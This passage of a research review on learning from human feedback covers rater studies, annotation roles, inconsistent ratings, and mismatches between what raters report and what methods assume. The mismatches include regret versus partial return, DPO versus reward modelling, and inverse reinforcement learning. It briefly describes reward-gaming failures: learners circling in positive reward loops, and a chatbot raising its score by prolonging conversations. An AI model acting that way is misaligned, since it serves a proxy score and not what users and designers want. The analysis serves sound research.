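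Dandekar and colleagues studied the effect by simulating a learner with limited ability on a seven-by-seven grid with one goal square and two cliff squares. The learner took a random action a fixed share of the time, however well it had been trained. A program acted as the rater and assumed a share of random actions that might or might not match the learner's true share. The learner then trained on the program's choices using contrastive preference learning. The table shows the learner's average return.

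| Random actions the rater assumes | Actual: none | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the 10% column, where a rater who assumed perfection did twice as well as one whose belief was correct. In the 30% column, the gain from a correct belief was small, and its error margin overlaps slightly with that of full optimism. Returns also did not fall steadily as the belief moved away from the truth. In the 50% column, the worst result came from a belief of 10%, not zero.

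Underestimating the learner also reduced its return more than overestimating it did. Assuming 10% clumsiness in a perfect learner cut its return by more than half, from 7.92 to 3.49. Assuming perfection in a learner that acted at random half the time lowered its return by only 1.09. On this grid, a designer who doesn't know how good the learner will be has some reason to prefer optimistic raters, though a real cliff might change that.

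### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car to test whether people's beliefs about a learner affect their choices. They assigned participants at random to three groups. One group first watched the car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake smoothly. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. Both clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, one car overtook a slow vehicle while the other waited behind it.

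The team recruited 259 people, kept the 146 who passed attention checks, and then dropped a few at random to leave 46 per group. It used only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence, and averaged these into one number per person.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.033 |
| Unsafe video against safe video | 0.015 |
| Unsafe video against no video | 0.229 |
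| Safe video against no video | 0.847 |

People who had watched the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had watched the good driver. The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we leave out ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group chose more cautiously than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time.

Neither video group differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can make raters' answers differ, but it provides little evidence of what raters believe when nobody shows them anything. The confidence filter may also distort the comparison, because a crash video might change which pairs people feel sure about, and then the groups' remaining answers would concern different pairs. Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter as quality control, since online participants who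 report low confidence have often rushed.

The crash may also have made people think about the dangers of driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues cite written answers about the skills the car still needed as evidence that the crash changed people's view of this car. GPT-4 scored the answers for how safe they made the car sound, and gave lower scores to the crash group. That supports their account, but people wrote the answers straight after the video and would probably have mentioned the crash anyway.

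These people were less willing to back a demanding manoeuvre if the learner had behaved badly before, whereas raters in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues gave the virtual dog higher ratings if its earlier behaviour had been bad. Both results are possible if raters use the learner's history both as a standard for judging improvement and as a basis for predicting its mistakes. No method covered so far allows for both uses.

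### Whose judgement a rater gives

A rating may reflect the wishes of someone other than the rater. A contractor who marks a chatbot's reply as harmful may be expressing a personal view, guessing at the company's policy or estimating what the public would think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts these possibilities by the role raters play in the system's design.

In the *extension* model, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case themselves. Raters try to answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. In the *evidence* model, raters tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, or the community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the *authority* model, a random or representative group of raters decides, as a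 small legislature would, and its verdict gives the designers a reason to comply even if they think it is mistaken.

Suppose ten people judge a reply and seven of them object to it. The table shows what Coyne's models imply about how to recruit those people, question them and use their answers.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the answers | What seven out of ten means |
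|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between raters | The designers would probably object; the other three made errors |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between raters | The reply is probably wrong |
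| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check fits, because disagreement is part of the answer | About 70% of the community objects |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check fits | The group has ruled against it, if a majority vote is a fair way to settle the matter |

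In this case, a reward model trained on the majority label learns "objectionable", and one trained on the share learns "70%". The majority label is defensible for a factual question, because if five raters are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if the designer wants to estimate public opinion, taking the majority discards the share, which is what the designer wanted to measure.

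Coyne argues that raters can't fill some roles at the same time. A company that rejects applicants for disagreeing with its staff can't claim that the remaining raters speak for the public, because it has removed the independence that would give them authority. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

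Published projects differ in the role they give raters, and some are inconsistent about it. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues (2022) openly uses extension. It describes the aim as matching the researchers' own preferences, and its screening favoured applicants who agreed with them. But raters were instructed to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and it wasn't clear whose sense of those words should count. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, in which some raters apply company policy, others their own judgement and others the standards of their community. Pooling these ratings treats them as answers to the same question. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

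In an early Anthropic project, Bai and colleagues (2022) let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a shared chat channel, and so mixed in their own views.

Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a role for each. For a chatbot, the role can be extension for tone, which is the company's business, evidence for a medical dose, and authority for whether to take sides on a disputed election. Coyne argues for what designers ought to want, based on a reading of their papers, but has no data on whether changing the wording moves raters from one role to another, and lists that among the things to test.

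### People who know that they are teaching

There is some evidence that people choose differently when they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The experimenters told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session.

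These people rejected more unfair offers (1 to 3 dollars) than the 103 people in the control group (p = 0.01). The groups did not differ on offers of 4 to 6 dollars. The results were similar whether the offer came from a person or an AI. In a second experiment, people rejected more unfair offers even when only others would meet the AI they had trained, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

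The experimenters paid 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down 3 dollars meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents. The result shows that people will act on a wish to teach fairness when it costs them very little.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU news item, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI later played again, after the experimenters told them their choices would no longer train anything. They kept rejecting unfair offers at the rate they had adopted while training the AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

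They present this as a problem for AI systems that learn from behaviour, and it is one for a system that learns from records of ordinary choices. If such a system took these rejections as plain reports of what people want for themselves, it would overestimate how much they dislike a low offer. Ratings are different because most raters know that they are training something. Their answers may report how they want the system to behave, which is what the designer wants to learn. This fits the finding by Ho and colleagues that people use praise and blame as messages to a learner. It also suggests that raters may take on something like Coyne's authority role without anyone offering it to them, since nobody asked the players to make the AI fair.

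### Answers without a preference behind them

All of these accounts assume the rater has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 study, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People without a view answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

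A constructed preference is a less extreme case. The person has relevant concerns but forms a judgement on the spot from whichever of them come to mind. The wording can then determine the answer. For example, people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate.

The form of the question can also decide which output a rater appears to prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose option A over option B but gave B a higher number. If raters of AI systems do the same, a reward model trained on their scores and one trained on their comparisons will rank the same two outputs in opposite orders, and neither the scores nor the comparisons show which order to trust.

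Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing what lies behind an answer by asking again and changing something that shouldn't matter. A designer can repeat the item later, reword it, swap the order of the options or ask about a different case that raises the same value. Large swings on a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another consistently takes it to mean "comforting", none of these checks will reveal the difference, because both raters will pass.

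Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In 683 cases the same person had rated two near-identical items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. The rate was much higher, at 55%, in a robustness check over about 44,000 pairs. But similar prompts can receive replies of different quality, and the replies were the same in fewer than half of the 136 cases.

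That left 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and chatbot. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

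These proportions cover only answers that had already changed by 15 points or more, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' sense of which content could support a real preference, so it is unsurprising that greetings were classed as non-attitudes. Some of the swings may instead have occurred because raters compared a reply with others they had recently seen. A rater with a stable preference could then fail the test by giving the same greeting a high score after poor replies and a low one after good replies.

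In the second data set, PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to an AI for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. It contained no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they judged to be equivalent in meaning.

| Pair with equivalent meaning | Average harm scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
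| Security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0, though both were for ways to override safety systems. In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse, and 8% of answers put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which request was worse.

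### Does it average out?

The usual defence of current practice is that random errors average out over many ratings. Answers from people with no view also average out, provided they really are random. Suppose people with a view prefer the short route to the middle one 88% of the time, and 30% of all answers come from people who have no view and pick at random. The short route still wins 77% of the comparisons. A learner that fits the logistic rule will infer a lead of 1.2 instead of 2, but it will rank the routes correctly.

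The PluriHarms pairs partly support this defence. For the security pair, more than a fifth of the raters changed their score by over 30 points, yet the two averages differ by only 1.1. Only the reactor pair shows a large shift in one direction, and more raters would not have removed that shift.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistent raters give systematically lower harm scores. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, relative to random sets of the same person's scores. People with below-average variation gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest. When they removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix describes simulated panels of five, in which the verdict changed for 17 requests with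 only the more consistent raters and for 11 with only the less consistent ones. The appendix does not show how those counts lead to 18.6%.

The measure is open to doubt because requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a stalker's request at 95 counts as less consistent than one who scores both at 90. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been better at telling mild requests from harmful ones, which would also explain their lower averages. The flipped verdicts are good evidence that a small panel's results depend on who sits on it, but weaker evidence that the discarded ratings reflected no preference.

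A second defence is that better statistical models can correct for the problem, for example by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that the different failures need different remedies, since a designer should discard a non-attitude but may need to ask a better question when a preference is constructed. Their point seems right for wording effects. A model can detect that two phrasings of the reactor request get different scores, but it cannot determine from the scores which phrasing brought out what people care about.

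Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording, which suggests that inattention isn't the only cause. When a greeting is scored 10, 50 and 100, the learner gets no information whether the rater was bored or had no opinion. The difference matters more to the designer, who could pay a bored rater to concentrate. Screening raters by background wouldn't help much in either case, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

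Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons involve an obvious difference in quality, where people probably do have stable preferences. They are concerned with harm, politics and other contested values. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items to measure how often raters contradict themselves would add only 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar rating project.

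## What goes wrong when method and rater disagree

Even a rater with a settled view can mislead a learner if the method treats the rating as a measure of a different quantity from the one the rater meant. Some of these mistakes don't change the learner's behaviour, while others make a robot take the longest route.

The most closely studied mistake is assuming that raters judge by partial return when they judge by regret. Most projects that compare short clips assume partial return, although regret predicted people's choices better in the delivery study. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues work out what a model learns when this assumption is wrong in this way.

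### An advantage function used as a reward

Reward modelling looks for the step scores that best predict the raters' choices. If raters choose according to regret, those scores are the optimal advantages, A*, and the subsequent reinforcement learning maximises A* instead of the reward.

In the three-route example, the first steps of the short, middle and long routes score 0, −2 and −6, and every later step scores 0. Each route's total therefore equals its first-step score. Each total is 3 above the true return, so the order is the same.

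Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general, using only the fact that the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has less. If advantages are treated as rewards, no policy can get a total reward above 0, and a policy that always takes the best action gets exactly 0. The most future reward available from any state is therefore 0, so an action's value is its own advantage. The best policy picks the action with the highest advantage at each step, which is also the best action under the original reward.

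The discount factor has no effect here, because a future value of 0 stays 0 at any weight. The partial return model can't recover the rater's discount factor from one-step clips, but that weakness doesn't matter in this case.

Using A* as the reward also speeds up learning, because the robot is penalized for a wrong turn as soon as it makes one. With −1 per step, it has to walk each route to the end before it can tell that its choice at the fork mattered. Programmers call a reward with such built-in guidance "shaped", and Ng, Harada and Russell had recommended almost exactly this shaping in 1999. Knox and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, in 100 small grids. It learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 error-free comparisons than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage function.

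Even so, the reinforcement learning step is unnecessary, because a learner that has A* can simply take the action with the highest score. Knox and colleagues call this acting greedily on the advantage.

### The constant that training leaves open

A learner only gets an estimate of A*. As with any score summed over clips of equal length, training doesn't determine the constant added to every step's score, so the best action in a state may score well above or below 0.

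| Added to every step | Short total | Middle total | Long total | Adding up chooses | Acting greedily chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Short | Short |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Short | Short |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No preference | Short |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | Long | Short |

Once the constant exceeds 1, the longest route has the highest total. A trainer who praises every step causes the same problem at the same threshold, but here the rater has done nothing unusual.

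One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, so that the best action always scores 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small grids, maximizing the sum of the scores performed identically to picking the highest-scoring action at each step. But they advise against it, because nobody can be sure that the raters judged by regret. If the raters judged by partial return, the learned scores are −1 for every step. The subtraction turns them all into 0, so every route the robot could take gets the same total.

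They prefer the remedy from the delivery game, which is to include clips that run past the end of the task. This suits both kinds of rater. In 30 grids, it brought the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way there. Without such clips, learners that added up the scores performed poorly, while greedy learners were hardly affected.

### Loops that pay

Even a small error can matter if the learner can repeat a loop. Knox and colleagues proposed that the total score of the best loop determines what the learner does. If that total is positive, a learner that adds up scores without discounting will circle for ever. This is a positive reward cycle, caused by estimation error instead of praise. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will always end the task, because its total score keeps falling as it continues.

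Either behavior may happen to suit the task. For example, a learner that never stops does badly on a delivery but well on a patrol. The hypothesis therefore predicts that adding up ratings will do worse than acting greedily when the loops lead the learner away from what the task requires, and at least as well when they lead it toward that.

The test used 90 grids of at most ten squares each. The best policy ended the task in 60 grids and continued forever in the other 30. Knox and colleagues varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the simulated rater made random errors, which gave 1,080 runs. Adding up and acting greedily performed differently in only 75 runs. Using the loops to predict which would do better gave the right answer in 73 of these, and in the other two both learners were close to the best possible performance.

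So the mistake was harmless in 93% of runs, which helps explain why methods based on partial return work as well as they do. But the grids were very small, and the comparisons came from a program that followed regret exactly. Nobody has worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell beforehand whether a learner will be too quick or too slow to finish.

The opposite mistake, in which the rater judges by partial return and the method assumes regret, is harder to excuse. When shown the first steps of the short and middle routes, the rater picks each about half the time, because both steps have a partial return of −1. After ten such choices, split evenly, the method calculates that the rater is about 77 times as likely to be indifferent to arriving soon as to be in a hurry. More comparisons of this kind increase that ratio.

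### Another meaning for a chatbot's reward model

The developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 trained reward models on people's comparisons of replies, and then trained the chatbot to maximise the score of its current reply alone. That amounts to a discount factor of 0, as if a reply had no effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody had explained this choice.

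If the raters judged by regret, it needs no explanation. The reward model's output is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, and a chatbot that picks the reply with the highest advantage is already taking the rest of the conversation into account. The code stays exactly the same, and the assumption of a zero discount factor drops out. (The decision here is a whole reply. Writing it one token at a time is only a way of producing it, since the user doesn't respond until it is finished.)

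This account is an attractive interpretation, not a finding about chatbot raters. It assumes they judge a reply by where it leaves the conversation, but the evidence for regret comes mostly from people who had learned the rules of a small game. A rater who rewards a pleasant answer without thinking about the next turn is reporting something closer to an immediate reward, and training on that rating with a discount factor of 0 really is short-sighted.

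The interpretation matters in practice when a developer trains on whole conversations. Summing the scores over many turns would also sum the unknown constants for each prompt, and if those constants were positive, the chatbot could raise its total score by keeping the user talking. Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to fit a true reward function instead, but the known method requires an estimate of the optimal advantage that training can adjust along with the reward. They regard this as an open research problem for systems as large as language models.

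### One algorithm for three kinds of trainer

With live ratings, a designer can't know beforehand which quantity a trainer will report. Shah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that would work for several. Their episodic COACH (E-COACH) changes the updates of the original. At step t of a trip it computes

e ← e + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + αγᵗef

The trace e never fades, so each rating f affects every earlier action in the trip. The factor γᵗ makes later ratings count for less, unlike in the original COACH.

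"Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace Under ..." proves that its algorithm, E-COACH, converges for three kinds of rating. If the ratings are rewards, the algorithm credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The average update is then the same as in REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts behaviour to increase expected return. If the ratings are advantages over current behaviour, the algorithm also credits each action with later advantages, but these average zero, so only the action's own advantage affects the average update.

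The third kind is policy feedback, where the trainer gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. E-COACH treats these labels as rewards. A learner that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each wrong action removes a term, so the trainer's target policy earns the highest total. The proof also shows that a learner close to the target policy loses at most Wδ. Here δ is the difference between their action probabilities, summed over actions and weighted by how often the target policy visits each state, and W is the largest possible magnitude of the return from the start.

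This last proof assumes that the labels never stop. In the fork example they stop when the robot reaches the door, and the robot loses only one label by taking a wrong turn. Without discounting, the short route earns 3, the middle one 0 + 4 = 4 and the long one 0 + 8 = 8. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 2.7, 3.1 and 5.1, so the robot still learns to take the long route. If the trainer kept giving 1 for standing at the door, the short route would earn 10 and the other two 9 each, and the theorem would apply.

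Shah and colleagues compare E-COACH with three other algorithms.

| Ratings | E-COACH | Original COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Converges | Behaves as if γ = 1 | Fails, because it never looks ahead | Converges |
| Right or wrong | Converges | Behaves as if γ = 1 | Works, if it explores enough | Converges |
| Advantage | Converges | Converges | No proof; had difficulty in simulation | No proof; did well in simulation |

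Ignoring the discount factor γ can change the decision. In one example, a learner receives rewards of 4 and then 10 if it goes left, or 10 at once if it goes right. Going left is better only when γ is above 0.6, but the original COACH always favors it.

The simulation tested each combination of method and rating type on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs of 150 attempts. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three types of rating. However, a program supplied the ratings, and they matched the definitions exactly. People give a surplus of praise that fits none of the definitions, and a trace that never fades would add all of it up.

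### What inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same problem with demonstrations. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask exactly how far a person can depart from the learner's model before the learner infers the wrong reward. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows how often the person takes each action. It then picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour if its model were right.

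An inferred reward can meet either of two standards of success. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| What the learner assumes about the person | Errors it tolerates: same best policies | Errors it tolerates: same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None; the ranking is out of reach even if the assumption is right |
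| Follows the logistic choice rule on action values | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (maximum causal entropy) | A wrong bonus weight, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong bonus weight |

Suppose a person takes the short route half the time, the long one 40% of the time and the middle one 10%. A learner that assumes the logistic rule infers correctly that the short route is best. But it also infers that the long route is better than the middle one, so if someone blocks the short route, the robot takes the long one. If the person instead mistakes the middle route for the shortest, they don't meet the condition in the table, and the learner gets even the best route wrong.

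None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the state. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct result, but when they tested this two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that it might not. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. The distance can reach at least 0.5 however small the error in the discount factor.

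Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. Any reward function that explains the person's choices under 0.91 will still explain them equally well after we add a bonus of 910 for stepping into the long route and a penalty of 1,000 for the next step, because the learner discounts the penalty to 910 and the two cancel. Under the person's real discount factor, the penalty is worth only 900, which leaves a gain of 10 for taking the long route, about three times the largest difference between the routes.

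Small errors in the observed behaviour can do similar damage. If β = 1, a person who loses 0.001 with each step takes the short route 33.4% of the time, while someone who gains 0.001 with each step takes it 33.2% of the time. The two want opposite things, but the learner would need to observe a great many trips to tell them apart.

These theorems describe the worst case. A learner that favours small or simple reward functions wouldn't infer a bonus of 910, and a person who gains or loses only 0.001 per step loses little if the learner misunderstands them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the failures, provided that the true reward remains among them. Their results show that the standard models offer no guarantee, but they don't show how large the errors usually are. An error in β, however, is harmless under both standards.

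### DPO and reward modelling when the formula is wrong

For single replies, reward modelling and DPO fit the same formula for raters' choices to the same comparisons. If the choices don't follow that formula, a flexible enough reward model and a flexible enough policy learn the same wrong scores, and training under the same penalty produces the same chatbot. A wrong preference model alone therefore gives neither method an advantage. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) lists both as sensitive to this error. It lists IPO, which uses win rates, as robust to it but sensitive to a wrong reference policy.

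A method can assume the wrong curve for turning rewards into choices. In a simulation, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) kept the rewards fixed and changed only the curve. DPO, which assumes a logistic curve, did worse as the true curve moved away from it, while two methods that don't assume a particular curve kept performing well. The drop was largest when the curve was very flat around zero, so that raters chose almost at random unless the gap in reward was large. The difference between the logistic and normal curves is smaller and hardly matters.

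The formula can also fail because no set of scores fits the ratings. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a less studied limit on DPO, and *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that disagreement between consistent raters is enough to cause it. Suppose a third of raters rank the routes short, middle, long; a third rank them middle, long, short; and a third rank them long, short, middle. Then two thirds prefer short to middle, two thirds prefer middle to long, and two thirds prefer long to short. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and both methods predict 50% for every pair. Otherwise, the highest-scoring route depends on which pairs the designer showed more often.

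Even when scores fit, they may not match any rater's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) says that fitting one model to people with different preferences produces a "mythical user". Suppose 70% of raters prefer the short route by 1 point and 30% prefer the middle one by 6. The short route wins 51% of comparisons, so the fitted model slightly favours it, but the middle route's average score across all raters is 1.1 points higher.

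The two methods give different results when a network is too limited to represent what it has to learn. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO fail even with unlimited comparisons that follow the logistic rule exactly. Its example has three responses and a policy with one adjustable number, θ, and can be adapted to the three routes. In the adapted version, the robot takes the middle, short and long routes in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts from θ = 0, and the penalty weight is κ = 4. The raters judge whole trips by return, but nearly all their comparisons are between the middle route and the long one.

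DPO fits those comparisons by setting θ to 1. The robot then takes the middle route 67% of the time, the long one 24% and the short one 9%. Its average return falls from −5.7 to −5.8, because it now takes the short route, which is the best, least often. A reward model with a separate score for each route would recover all three scores from the same data. Training the same limited policy on those scores moves θ in the opposite direction, to about −0.43. The robot then takes the short route 48% of the time, and its average return is −5.3.

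DPO can also have the advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods for every combination of adequate and limited networks, again assuming that raters follow the logistic rule.

| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy adequate | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy too limited | Reward modelling at least as good | Depends on the case; equal if both have the same limits |

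Shi and colleagues checked these predictions by freezing parts of a language model with 774 million parameters, and the results agreed. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned more from the same data than DPO did. They explain that a reward model only has to score finished replies, while a policy has to learn the value of every token along the way, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. The experiments were small, but the paper cites several larger studies that show the same pattern.

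With κ = 1 and a lead of 2 for the short route, the policy still favours the middle route after ideal training if the reference policy takes it more than 7.4 times as often as the short one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO then pursues a different goal from reward modelling. That seems too strong, because the penalty causes this failure under both methods. They acknowledge that reward modelling with the same penalty also ends up favouring the middle route. With unlimited comparisons that follow the logistic rule, DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy.

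### The mismatches side by side

The table applies five readings to the three-route robot, with γ = 1 and exact ratings that stop at the door. Each row shows what the rater reports, and each column shows what the method assumes. "Harmless" means the robot still learns to take the short route, "slower" means outdated ratings can delay that learning, and "wrong" means the robot prefers another route or can't choose. When the rater reports long-run worth, a rating of zero stands for a worth of −6, as in the earlier example. Advise counts any positive rating as "right" and any negative one as "wrong". In the last column, the rater compares first steps at the fork using that row's quantity.

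The bottom row assumes an exact advantage function. Adding more than 1 to its value at each step would change "harmless" to "wrong" for the reward method and for E-COACH, because both sum the values from later steps.

| Rater reports | Reward (adds up) | Long-run worth (TAMER) | Gain over current behaviour (E-COACH) | Right or wrong (Advise) | Regret (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the step | Match | Wrong: can't choose | Harmless | Wrong: can't choose | Wrong: infers that the rater doesn't care |
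| Long-run worth | Wrong: middle | Match | Wrong: middle | Wrong: short and middle tie | Harmless |
| Gain over current behaviour | Slower | Slower | Match | Slower | Harmless |
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | Wrong: long | Harmless | Wrong: long | Match | Harmless |
| Optimal advantage | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Match |

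## Ways to make method and rater agree

A designer who suspects a mismatch can change the method's assumption to fit what raters actually report, or change the raters' task so that their answers fit the assumption. Knox and colleagues changed the assumption, replacing partial return with regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the task because, they argue, no formula will match real people exactly. A designer may also change the task to get a particular kind of answer, for instance because partial return is easier to compute.

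### Showing raters the score

In their first experiment, each participant compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips from the delivery game, answering "Which shows better behavior?" for each pair. A group of 39 saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its score. A group of 43 saw each clip's regret, labelled as the opportunity cost, and the two numbers used to calculate it: the best possible score from the start and the best score still possible after the van's moves. A control group of 42 saw only the clips.

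Raters who saw the numbers used them, although nobody told them to. A rule that always picks the clip with the higher partial return predicted 48.6% of the control group's answers and 75.3% of the answers from people who saw partial return. The corresponding rule for regret predicted 55.9% of the control group's answers and 75.8% of the answers from people who saw regret.

The researchers then split each group's answers into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set, and counted how often the function led to near-optimal driving. Answers given with either kind of display led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers did, although the advantage of the partial return display vanished at the largest training set size.

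A real project can't copy this display, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function the project is trying to learn. The experiment shows how much raters' answers can change when they see the relevant number.

### Training raters and rewording the question

In the second experiment, people learned to work out the score for themselves. One group learned to calculate partial return, called the "score so far". Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the value of the end state. This sum is enough to compare the regrets of two clips when both start in the same place and nothing is random. Each trained group practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then compared 50 new pairs without feedback.

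A third experiment changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the results of all the experiments, including two follow-ups. "Fit" is the share of answers that match the target score if raters make no errors. The significance tests used the loss under the logistic rule instead of fit.

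| Intervention | Target | People (influenced, control) | Fit in control group | Fit in influenced group | Significant shift? | Learned reward, against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Displayed score | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
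| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
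| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

Training people to use partial return worked, but the partial return method learned worse rewards from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to having too few pairs with a clip that ended early, which meant the answers did not determine the constant in the reward. When they added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, and calculated the answers to those pairs from the true reward, the partial return method improved for every group.

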